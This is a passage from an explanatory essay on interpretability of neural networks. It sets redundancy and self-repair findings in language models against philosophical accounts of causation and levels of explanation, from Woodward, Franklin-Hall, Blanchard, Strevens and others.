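For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, A is 4, K is 0 and the output is 9. If an engineer sets A to zero, K becomes 4 and the output is still 9, so A seems to do nothing. Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this mistake by letting the engineer hold K at its actual value of 0. Setting A to zero then lowers the output to 5, which shows that A is a cause. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, defines causes similarly, by removing the cause without letting the backup it blocked switch on.

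Researchers have found similar behaviour in language models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described "backup heads", attention heads in GPT-2 Small that become more active when researchers remove others. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer made another increase its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found such "self-repair" in models of various families and sizes. It usually made up for only part of the lost effect, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

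*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes that these components are backups that switch on. Suppose unit A adds 6 to an output, and another unit that reads A always subtracts 2 in response. Deleting A lowers the output by only 4 because the other unit stops subtracting, which looks like repair. The paper calls the second unit a counterweight. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu gradually weakened the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer. Of 81 downstream components, 52 acted as counterweights, and their responses followed nearly straight lines. Components that switched on only after a large loss would have produced a bend.

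The paper also tested the GPT-2 Small circuit in which Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Backups that do switch on may exist in other tasks, since the paper covers only two. Halpern's test works for both counterweights and backups. If the engineer holds the counterweight at −2 while deleting A, the output falls by the full 6.

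### How many causes do researchers miss?

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers systematically miss redundant causes because they usually change one component at a time. Backups are easier to find, since a researcher can remove the components already identified and see which others begin to matter. Causes that act simultaneously are harder to find because removing any one of them may have almost no effect, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

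Mueller recommends using varied inputs, testing some components together, and activating components as well as removing them. In the network with unit K, setting A to 10 reveals A's effect even when K isn't held fixed, because K stays at 0 and the output rises to 15.

Mueller also points out that causal dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one unit in a network may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, without the first affecting the output. Researchers who keep only the units that affect the output may therefore fail to explain how the network produces its intermediate results.

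To illustrate this, Mueller re-examined Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not what activated it. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the output and found a chain of earlier features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. *Skill Path* (2024) proposes testing the whole path as well as each link before concluding that the first component affects the last.

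Mueller acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. Effects in networks usually add up, so removing one component normally makes at least a small difference. Nobody therefore knew how often researchers miss causes in this way.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for redundant causes by combining two kinds of intervention. The loan example shows why this helps. Clearing either the low total or the judgment for the refused applicant doesn't change the decision, but adding either problem for a successful applicant leads to a refusal, which reveals both causes. If the bank refused only people with both problems, clearing one would change the decision, but adding one would not.

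The corresponding methods in a network are to put activations from an altered input into a normal run, and to put normal activations into a run on the altered input. Chen and colleagues applied both to GPT-2 Small. The second method detected some connections that the first did not. Removing one of these connections alone had little effect, as one would expect if another could replace it. These connections also tended to come from components with the same function.

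Chen and colleagues then deleted whole circuits from the model. On three tasks, performance fell more when the deleted circuits had been found with both methods than when circuits of the same size had been found with the usual method alone. This suggests that the usual method misses redundant causes. However, the new circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output, because one of several redundant components is enough to reproduce it. The results support Mueller's warning, but they come from one small, old model and don't show how common the problem is in current models.

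Neuroscientists have also used joint interventions to detect redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover in time, which suggests that each side could restore the other.

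Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a small group, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does in language models from three families. Even then, the conclusions can depend on how the neurons are changed. In one of the paper's studies, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

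## Why a complete low-level description explains little

A network's weights already give a full causal account of how it turns an input into an output, so it is puzzling that anyone still needs an explanation. The puzzle consists of four claims that all seem true:

1. The weights and the input fix every activation and the output.
2. Researchers can read all these numbers exactly, change any of them and run the network again.
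3. They can therefore find out any causal fact about the network's units and connections.
4. Having access to these facts does not make anyone understand the network's behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues write in the 2025 version of their paper that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model, but that explanations at this level are typically "not transparent to humans". In 2023, they had called black-box models "in some sense easily explainable".

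Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can measure and move every atom at will. They call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers start with the mathematics and do experiments to understand it, whereas physicists observe something and then look for mathematics to describe it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define the "straightforward explanation" of an output as a complete record, or trace, of the computation that produced it. If a network f turns x into y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. The output follows deductively from true premises, and every step gives a cause. They still consider the trace a poor explanation in most cases, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

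A tiny invented network shows what can be missing. It takes two positive numbers and has two hidden units:

A ← x₁ − x₂, or 0 if this is negative

B ← x₂

output ← A + B

For the inputs 7 and 4, A is 3, B is 4 and the output is 7. That is the whole trace, but a better explanation is that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. If the second input had been 5, A would have been 2 and B would have been 5, but the output would still have been 7. Someone who had only the trace might think that the 4 supplied more than half of the answer, even though any positive number up to 7 would have given the same output.

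### The size of the description

A little algebra is enough to find the rule in a network with two hidden units, but not in a current language model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. The download takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Printed at 1,000 to a page, the weights would fill 2.8 billion pages.

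The model's weights include 896 groups called experts, of which it uses 16 for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Processing a token uses only 104 billion of the model's weights. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, that is about 208 billion operations, not counting some arithmetic that compares the tokens with one another. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 6,600 years.

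This is the work for a single token, and the model has to process every token in the prompt. For a ten-token question, one person would need about 66,000 years to write out the trace that leads to the first token of the reply.

### What "complete" leaves out

The weights describe how one trained network runs on given inputs, but not why training produced those weights. An engineer would have to train another network, or estimate the result, to find out whether the bank's network would have treated self-employed people better if the old records had included more of them.

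The weights also don't specify what the inputs refer to. Two banks could have networks with identical weights, where the third number on the form is how many payments the applicant has missed at the first bank and how many times they have moved house at the second. The same form, with a 3 in that position, would produce the same activations and the same score in both networks. But the explanation "You were refused because of three missed payments" could be true only at the first bank. Similarly, one of Harding's conditions for saying that activations represent a property is that they carry information about that property, and checking this requires knowing something about the inputs as well as the network.

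Hardware and surrounding software can matter too. Cosmic rays can disrupt the electronics on balloon-borne telescopes, flipping stored bits and corrupting the data. Creel uses this example in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* to show that a person can know a program's code and still not know what happened during a particular run. People usually interact with a language model through a system that includes other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the model may not explain such a system, especially if it combines several models or lets them use tools.

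These omissions account for only part of the puzzle. If we want to explain how the loan network turned the numbers on one form into 0.31, the weights and the input leave nothing out. The two-unit network has no unexplained training history, yet its trace still doesn't show that it returns the larger number.

### What the description can and cannot provide

The low-level description is still informative, because a researcher with the weights and a computer can answer any what-if question about the activations by making the change and recomputing the output.

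However, each recomputation tests only one change, and the researcher has to choose which. A network with only 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units that might matter jointly, and about 166 million groups of three. The weights determine the result of every such test, but they don't show which tests are worth doing. In the two-unit network, the useful fact is that the smaller input makes no difference as long as it stays the smaller one. No single recomputation reveals this, because it holds across a whole range of changes.

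Another shortcoming of a complete low-level description is its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who connects understanding with compression. Someone who understands an idealised pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with an equation and a starting position. Compression is not sufficient for understanding, since zipping a document makes it shorter but no clearer. Similarly, a network's weights are much shorter than a table of every possible input and output, but they don't help people see the pattern.

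Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that for people to understand an explanation, its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs it covers. A list of weights fails the first condition because it grows exactly as fast as the network does, and a collection of traces fails the second because it needs a new entry for every input. The explanation "it returns the larger number" meets the second condition because it stays the same length however many pairs of numbers it covers.

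Anyone who knows the rule can also predict, without doing the calculation, that the inputs 900 and 35 will give 900. Creel points out that unless a network is very small, people would struggle to predict its output without working through the whole calculation. She also allows that the only way to predict the result of some computations may be to carry them out. If part of a network's behaviour is like that, researchers will not find a shorter explanation of it.

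Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about networks that do well on new data, because such a network must have picked up regularities from its training data, which an explanation can describe briefly. A network trained on randomised data may only have memorised its examples, and there might be no better explanation than a list of them. Whether a good short explanation exists therefore depends on the network, and a causally complete low-level description doesn't guarantee one.

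### Stepping through a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made more precise the idea that a person who could follow every step of a calculation would understand it. He calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and "in *reasonable* time step through every calculation" needed for a prediction. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also describes a form of transparency that concerns training. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, it can be proved that training will arrive at a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

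What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks that, given human limits, people can disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. At one operation per second, a person could do 3,600 operations in an hour and about 32 million in a year. Kimi K3 needs thousands of times more than that yearly total, so it isn't simulatable by any standard a person could meet.

Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that a large model may need little work for one prediction. For example, a decision tree may have a huge number of branches, but each case follows only one path through them. Similarly, Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for each token.

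Lipton also warns that weights can seem more intuitive than they are. In a linear model that predicts the risk of flu, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who looked only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

Borrowing Lipton's terms, Geiger and colleagues (2023) say that a high-level model should have few enough variables and connections for a person to contemplate the whole model at once. They also say that each variable should stand for a concept people understand.

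Creel argues that stepping through a computation is not enough to understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that this could take longer than a human lifetime, and that even someone who finished might not understand how the steps combine or how much each contributed to the result. In the two-unit network, for example, anyone can check that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, but many people could do so without noticing the rule.

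She has another objection to tests based on single predictions. Suppose a program rejects blank forms at once with an error message. Tracing what happens to a blank form would be easy, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the program treats completed ones. Following every possible path isn't practical either, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. She argues that to anticipate a program's behaviour, people need to know its parts and how they relate.

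Creel therefore separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. An engineer can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an image and so arrive at the classification. But unless the engineer can also explain why these responses amount to recognising a cat, the network lacks functional transparency. Creel's distinction identifies precisely what a person with all the weights still doesn't know, which is the algorithm the network follows.

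### Damaging a microprocessor

A complete low-level description can also lead people to the wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. The Visual6502 project had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so the researchers could simulate the voltage on every wire as the chip ran a game.

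Electrical engineers already have a good explanation of how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and performs an operation such as adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore check whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

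Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by observing what an animal can no longer do after that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and testing whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The results were as follows (the published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors).

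| Effect of forcing a transistor on | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Some of the 186 transistors, when individually forced on, stop Donkey Kong but leave the other two games running. On Woodward's criterion, the state of each is therefore a cause of whether Donkey Kong starts. But this does not make them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because what the transistors do is carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

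Correlation-based methods misled in much the same way. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct connection with brightness.

Some of the trouble comes from the experiment's design. A transistor that is always on is in an abnormal state, much like a network unit that a researcher has set to zero. Testing only the first frame could also miss damage that shows up later in the game. Jonas and Kording think the results would have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, because the failures would then have pointed to the parts that perform it. Choosing the wrong behaviour to study can therefore be as much of a problem as choosing the wrong level of description.

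A chip may also be a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, that brains do far more in parallel, and that brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor, it involves no randomness, and an experimenter can change anything in the simulation.

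Neural networks share some of these advantages, but a trained network has no separate program for each task. The chip reads each game from memory, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are in the programs, not the transistors. If a network handles French differently from Spanish, the difference must come from how its weights respond to the text. Units in a network can therefore specialise in ways that transistors don't, so finding that removing a unit harms only one task is better evidence of specialisation than the same finding on a chip.

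The study shows, with a single example, that someone can test every part of a system, reach only true causal conclusions, and still get the wrong idea of how the system works. It doesn't show that similar experiments on networks are generally misleading.

### Whether the fault lies with the reader

Perhaps the low-level description is fine and people are just not clever enough to use it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that opacity can mean either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people trying to learn about it. Lipton's "reasonable time" depends on human abilities, and a reader who thought a billion times faster could work through the computation for one Kimi K3 token in a few minutes.

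When readers can't understand a microprocessor from a list of its 3,510 transistors, the description is partly at fault. Students who would be lost in that list can understand the same chip when a teacher describes it in terms of registers and adders.

Extra speed would not be enough either. A computer running Kimi K3 already carries out all 208 billion operations for each token, and nobody would say that this gives it an explanation of the output. A more capable reader would have to do something else, such as notice from the weights of the two-unit network that it returns the larger number, which is a higher-level description. AI systems may become much better than people at working out such descriptions for large networks. They could then derive explanations from weights where people can't, but the explanation would still be the higher-level description rather than the weights themselves.

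A sufficiently powerful mind might see all the consequences of the weights at once, and so might need no explanation beyond the list of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can allow for this, since they hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe may need more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. But whether a change would affect the output doesn't depend on the reader. Replacing the 4 with a 5 doesn't change the two-unit network's answer, and any mind that understood the network would have to know that.

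Most explanations of models are for people, so an AI system that understood a network would still have to pass on what it had learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that models use "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into terms that humans understand. They call the opposite conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, given good explanations, enough time and suitable tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is.

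If the weak form is false, an AI system might know why the bank's network refused an applicant but be unable to explain the refusal to them. If the weak form is true, people would still have to test the AI system's explanation against what happens inside the network, because the system could produce a plausible story as easily as a loan officer could. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that causal explanations in terms that people understand are "easy to come by, but difficult to trust".

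## Choosing the right level of description

"It returns the larger of its two inputs" seems to explain the two-unit network better than a list of its weights does, but Woodward's theory makes it hard to say why. If explanations answer what-if questions, a better explanation should presumably answer more of them. A reader can use the weights to answer every question the short rule answers and others, such as what the output would be if an engineer cut the connection between the first input and unit A.

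### Why the most detailed description seems to win

In 2003, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed that an explanation is deeper if its generalisation is more invariant, for example because it is more accurate or holds under more interventions or background conditions. Weslake points out in *Explanatory Depth* (2010) that the laws of fundamental physics do best on all these measures. On Woodward and Hitchcock's account, then, biologists and economists could never explain anything as deeply as physics could.

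Franklin-Hall makes a similar point about descriptions of a system's parts. Someone who knows only that pressing a car's accelerator makes it go faster can't tell what would happen if part of the engine failed. A description of the engine's parts would let them work that out and also predict the effect of the accelerator. She concludes that, by Woodward's standard, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished".

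Woodward once argued that high-level explanations supply something that detailed ones lack. His example was a mole of gas in a cylinder. Someone pulls back the piston while a heater keeps the temperature constant, and the pressure falls. One explanation follows each of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules through its collisions. Another uses the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law shows that doubling the volume halves the pressure, and Woodward held that the molecular explanation leaves out this kind of information. Weslake replies that physicists obtain the information by applying the molecular explanation to a range of possible starting states. Every what-if question about the pressure therefore corresponds to some question about molecules, and physics can in principle answer it.

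Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that a lower-level description may leave out no information. But he argues that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, and that an answer nobody has derived from that description doesn't count. Richard Feynman helped to create the quantum theory that describes electrons, yet in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained it by identifying what it depends on.

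This reply is less convincing for neural networks. A computer can recalculate a network's output for any change a researcher specifies, whereas nobody can calculate share prices from particle physics. Woodward also says that a derivation can count as displayed even if no human can follow it. A defender of high-level explanations of networks therefore needs another reason to prefer them.

### Proportionality

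One possible reason to prefer a less detailed description comes from an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone trains a pigeon to peck only at red targets, then shows it a scarlet one, and it pecks. Both "because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" cite a cause by Woodward's criterion, since changing the target to blue would have prevented the peck. But we couldn't infer from the first explanation that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more.

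Woodward adapted this idea in 2010. He required an explanation to convey accurately when the effect would have been different, without distinguishing between states of the cause that have the same effect. "Red or not red" meets both requirements, while a list of a hundred shades meets only the first.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober showed that the second requirement was too strict. Suppose a quantity X determines a quantity Y, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. "Y was 6 because X was 3" seems a good explanation, even though 22 would have given the same result. In 2018, Woodward dropped the requirement. Under his new version, we compare true causal explanations of the same outcome and, other things being equal, prefer the one that shows more fully what the outcome depends on. The explanation that cites "scarlet" is then true but worse than the one that cites "red", because it omits some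 of that dependence.

Under the new version, a complete list of shades that marks which ones make the pigeon peck shows as much about the pecking as "red" does, which Yablo might not have wanted. Woodward calls such a list less economical but finds no other fault with it. Proportionality therefore allows the high-level description but does not require it.

### Conditional irrelevance and stability

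Woodward's main defence of high-level explanations is a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. Low-level variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on a high-level variable, if three things are true:

1. Some intervention on the high-level variable would change the outcome.
2. Some intervention on the low-level variables would change the outcome.
3. Once an intervention has fixed the high-level variable, no further intervention on the low-level variables that is consistent with its value would change the outcome.

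The third condition has a simple mathematical form when the low-level state determines the high-level value. Let l and l′ be any two low-level states, h(l) the high-level value that goes with l, and E(do(l)) the outcome when an intervention produces l. Then

if h(l) = h(l′), E(do(l)) = E(do(l′))

In the pigeon example, l is the exact shade and h(l) is whether that shade is red. Changing the shade from scarlet to crimson leaves h(l) the same, and the pigeon still pecks. Changing it to blue stops the pecking, but it also changes h(l).

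The condition requires every low-level state that shares a high-level value to have the same effect. If the pigeon pecked at scarlet and crimson but ignored maroon, the exact shade would still matter among red targets, so "red" would be the wrong variable.

Whether conditional irrelevance holds is a fact about the world, and nothing guarantees that it holds anywhere. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who imagine what they loosely call "model chaos", where everything depends on microscopic detail and an engineer would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. The same could be true of some of a network's behaviour, which would then have no short explanation.

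Woodward also allows for exceptions. He considers it good enough that a gas with a given temperature and volume will behave as the gas laws predict for all but a negligible share of the possible arrangements of its molecules. Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on what is being explained. Once the temperature is known, much of a gas's behaviour can be explained without quantum mechanics, but its specific heat, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, cannot. If some low-level details remain relevant, a good explanation can combine levels. Woodward expects this in psychology, where facts about neurons probably matter to some behaviour even once the psychological facts are fixed.

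He treats stability as another virtue of causal explanations. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The link between red targets and pecking is fairly unstable, since it fails if somebody turns off the lights or blindfolds the pigeon.

Woodward claims only that when conditional irrelevance holds, the high-level explanation is "no worse" than the low-level one, not that it is better, even for someone who could produce both. This is a weak conclusion for interpretability researchers, who usually can produce both. They could still prefer the shorter explanation because people can use it, but that reason concerns the people using the explanation rather than what the output depends on.

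### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality and stability can't identify the right level at all, because Woodward places almost no restrictions on what may count as a variable. She illustrates differences of level with a car that crashes on a bend at 50 mph. Suppose it would have crashed at any speed over 30 mph and at no lower speed. Two explanations are available:

- The car was travelling at 50 mph rather than 20 mph.
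- The car was travelling at over 30 mph rather than at 30 mph or less.

Most people would prefer the second. But both fully satisfy Woodward's 2010 requirements, because in each case one value of the cause goes with a crash and the other with no crash. Franklin-Hall points out that, for any event, somebody can pair the exact state that preceded it with one exact state that would have prevented it, and call the pair a variable.

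The 50-or-20 explanation seems worse because it omits every other speed. Franklin-Hall therefore considers adding a requirement of exhaustivity: the values of the cause should together cover every way the outcome, or its absence, could come about. "Over 30 mph" is then a better explanation than "50 mph". Unfortunately, "over 30 mph, or a burst tyre, or a sleeping driver" is better still, and a longer list would be even better. The best explanation would be that at least one of the things that could have caused a crash was present.

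Franklin-Hall applies exhaustivity to an ordinary explanation in ecology, that rabbits have become scarce because foxes multiplied the season before. An ecologist following exhaustivity would instead say only that there had been a boom in foxes, a flood, human hunting, rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says such explanations induce "explanatory hypoxia" because they are so high-level that they give too little information about what happened.

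Requiring stability as well as exhaustivity does not rule out causes that are too broad to be informative. A pigeon that pecks at red targets may also peck when someone offers it food. Its response to red requires light, and its response to food may require moving air to carry the smell, so a cause that combines red and food depends on more background conditions than red alone. If stability favors specific causes and exhaustivity favors broad ones, the best explanation might lie somewhere in between. But someone can avoid this tradeoff by building the background conditions into the cause, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air, and so on". This variable is exhaustive and perfectly stable, but it is even less informative about what made the pigeon peck.

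She considers two ways to restrict the variables. One is to admit only "natural" properties, which some metaphysicians believe in, but she suspects philosophers would just copy their list of natural properties from the sciences. The other, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. She objects that the right level would then depend on which tools people happen to have. Campbell's restriction would also exclude very little in a neural network, because researchers can set any combination of activations.

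### Two replies

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall has misunderstood why exhaustivity is valuable. On Woodward's account, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, rather than list everything that could have produced it.

As an explanation of a crash, "over 30 mph" covers more speeds than "50 mph rather than 20 mph" and still contains all its useful information, because slowing to 20 is one way of not exceeding 30. But "over 30 mph or a burst tyre" does not contain everything in "over 30 mph". It leaves open whether a tyre had burst, so it doesn't tell us that slowing down alone would have prevented the crash.

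Different speeds are alternatives, since a car can't travel at 35 and 50 mph at once, whereas speeding and a burst tyre are distinct circumstances that can occur together. Blanchard proposes that an explanation improves when it covers more alternatives to the circumstances already cited, and gets worse when it adds distinct circumstances that made no difference on this occasion, because it then wrongly suggests that other interventions, such as changing the tyre, would have worked. Together, these two principles make "over 30 mph" a better explanation than either the more detailed one or the vaguer one, without appealing to natural properties.

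Woodward's reply concerns general causal relationships rather than single events. He agrees that red targets, tickling and electrical stimulation may all make a pigeon peck, but he would represent them as three variables, each with its own arrow to pecking. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without showing it anything red, and a blindfold blocks the effect of the target but not that of tickling. A single variable that combines all three omits these facts, so it shows less of what pecking depends on and does worse by the standard of proportionality. In Woodward's view, two variables are fully distinct if every combination of their values is conceptually possible.

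Both replies rule out the absurdly long lists. Blanchard's also ranks the moderate explanation above both more specific and more abstract ones, but only for single events. He thinks that a question such as "Why do pigeons peck?" may well deserve a list of every cause, so his principles give little guidance to a researcher who wants to explain a network's general pattern of behaviour.

Woodward covers general patterns, but his preference for separate variables needs a rule for when to stop adding them. He mentions one from statistics, where researchers stop adding causes once they can't reliably distinguish the next one's effect from zero. Interpretability researchers can measure effects far more exactly, so under this rule they might have to include thousands of units with tiny effects.

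Neither reply determines which variables to start from. Suppose two units have activations a and b, which can take any combination of values. Their sum and difference can too, so they are equally distinct. "The sum was positive" describes one variable for a researcher who uses the sum and difference, but mixes two variables for a researcher who uses a and b. Woodward says he has no general account of when to combine variables, and this freedom to choose variables becomes a bigger problem when researchers match whole algorithms to networks.

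### Can a high-level explanation be better?

Weslake believes that high-level explanations can be deeper than those of fundamental physics. According to Woodward, Weslake's reason is that high-level explanations apply to a wider range of possible systems, including physically impossible ones. The ideal gas law, for example, would still hold if molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men moved the molecules in the right way, and that this possibility doesn't help the law explain real gases.

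Michael Strevens argues for high-level explanations differently. He starts with the low-level causal story, written as a deduction of the outcome from its physical causes. He then removes each premise that the deduction doesn't need, or replaces it with a weaker one that is still sufficient. For the car, he would weaken "50 mph" to "over 30 mph" and remove the colour of the paint. The premises that remain are the explanation. Extra detail makes it worse, because that detail made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

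Strevens also has to stop "over 30 mph" from being weakened further to "over 30 mph or a burst tyre", which would still be sufficient for a crash. He therefore requires a cause to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways of realising it must be close to one another according to fundamental physics. A rock and a sonic boom can both shatter a bottle, but they are too different physically to be ways of realising the same cause.

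The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether physics provides a principled measure of this closeness. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, are also a well-known awkward case. They apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies, pairs that have little in common physically. Strevens allows ecologists to put such differences into a "framework", a set of background facts that they take for granted, but he thinks the explanation would be deeper if they spelled those facts out. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues instead that frameworks improve explanations.

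Strevens's procedure suits neural networks better than it suits ecology in one respect. An interpretability researcher can write out a network's arithmetic and test which parts don't affect the output, whereas nobody can write out the physics of a fox. Cohesion is harder to apply to networks, because the same network can run on very different chips. Physical closeness is therefore the wrong measure, and researchers would have to decide for themselves which activations count as close.

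Elliott Sober takes the opposite view to Strevens about detail. In a 1999 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he gives three reasons for thinking that lower-level explanations are objectively superior. First, adding low-level detail never spoils an explanation, and the worst anyone can say is that it "explains too much". Second, the low-level parts produce the high-level behaviour. Third, physics is causally complete in a way that other sciences are not, whereas how illuminating people find an explanation is partly subjective.

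The second and third reasons also apply to networks, since the arithmetic produces the output and leaves nothing out. The first depends on whether the explanation also shows which details matter. If the explanation is "The car crashed because it was going at 50 mph", the reader can't tell whether 45 would have been safe. Adding "and any speed over 30 would have had the same result" solves this, and including the exact speed then does no harm. But someone who knows which details matter already has the high-level explanation.

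### What each theory recommends for one unit

These theories give different answers even for a tiny invented network. It has three inputs and two hidden units, with activations u and v:

u ← 2x₁ − x₂

v ← x₃ − 5, or 0 if this is negative

output ← 1 if u or v is positive, and 0 otherwise

For the inputs 3, 2.3 and 1, u is 3.7, v is 0 and the output is 1. While v stays at 0, the output depends only on the sign of u.

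Woodward's three conditions confirm this. Changing u from positive to negative changes the output, whether we describe the change as a change of sign or as a change from 3.7 to −2. But if the sign is held fixed, changing the size of u has no effect: the output is 1 whether u is 0.1 or 500, and 0 whether u is −2 or −40. The size of u is therefore irrelevant to the output, conditional on its sign.

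The table shows what each criterion would recommend as an explanation of why the output was 1.

| Criterion | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Answering the most what-if questions | The complete calculation |
| Proportionality, 2010 version | A tie between "u was 3.7 rather than −2" and "u was positive rather than not" |
| Proportionality with Franklin-Hall's exhaustivity | "u or v was positive" |
| Stability alone | "u or v was positive" |
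| Woodward's 2018 account | "u was positive", or equally its exact value with the full rule |
| Blanchard's two principles | "u was positive" |
| Strevens's procedure | "u was positive" |
| Sober's view | The complete calculation |

Stability favours the combined cause here because the link between u and the output disappears whenever v is positive. Franklin-Hall expected stability to count against combined causes. It did in the pigeon example but does not here, so its effect depends on the system. Strevens's verdict holds only if activity in one unit is not close to activity in the other. If a researcher's measure treated them as close, Strevens's procedure would continue to the more general description "u or v was positive".

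Woodward, Blanchard and Strevens all accept "u was positive" as an explanation, but they would respond differently to an engineer who insisted on giving the full arithmetic. Strevens would call the extra numbers a defect. Woodward wouldn't object as long as the engineer also showed which changes matter. Blanchard leans towards thinking the shorter explanation is better, although his reply to Franklin-Hall doesn't depend on it.

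The answer can change with what is being explained. Suppose the engineer wants to know why the output stayed at 1 after she subtracted 1 from u. The size of u now matters, because the output would have changed to 0 if u had started at 0.5. If she wants to explain the network's behaviour on all inputs, she also has to mention v, which Woodward would have her list as a separate cause.

Exceptions can matter more in a network than in a gas. Suppose the output also fell to 0 whenever u exceeded 1,000, which never happens with ordinary inputs. By Woodward's relaxed standard, the sign of u would still explain ordinary outputs. Physicists can ignore the exceptional arrangements of molecules in a gas because they are so rare, but an attacker could search for inputs that push u above 1,000. An engineer securing the network would therefore need an explanation that included the exception.

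## Causal abstraction: testing whether a simple algorithm describes a network

Anyone can check "u was positive" against the two-unit network, because it fits on three lines. With a larger network, researchers usually have to start by guessing an algorithm that would produce the behaviour. They can then use causal abstraction to test whether the network follows that algorithm or reaches the same answers in some other way. They change something in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and see whether the effects match.

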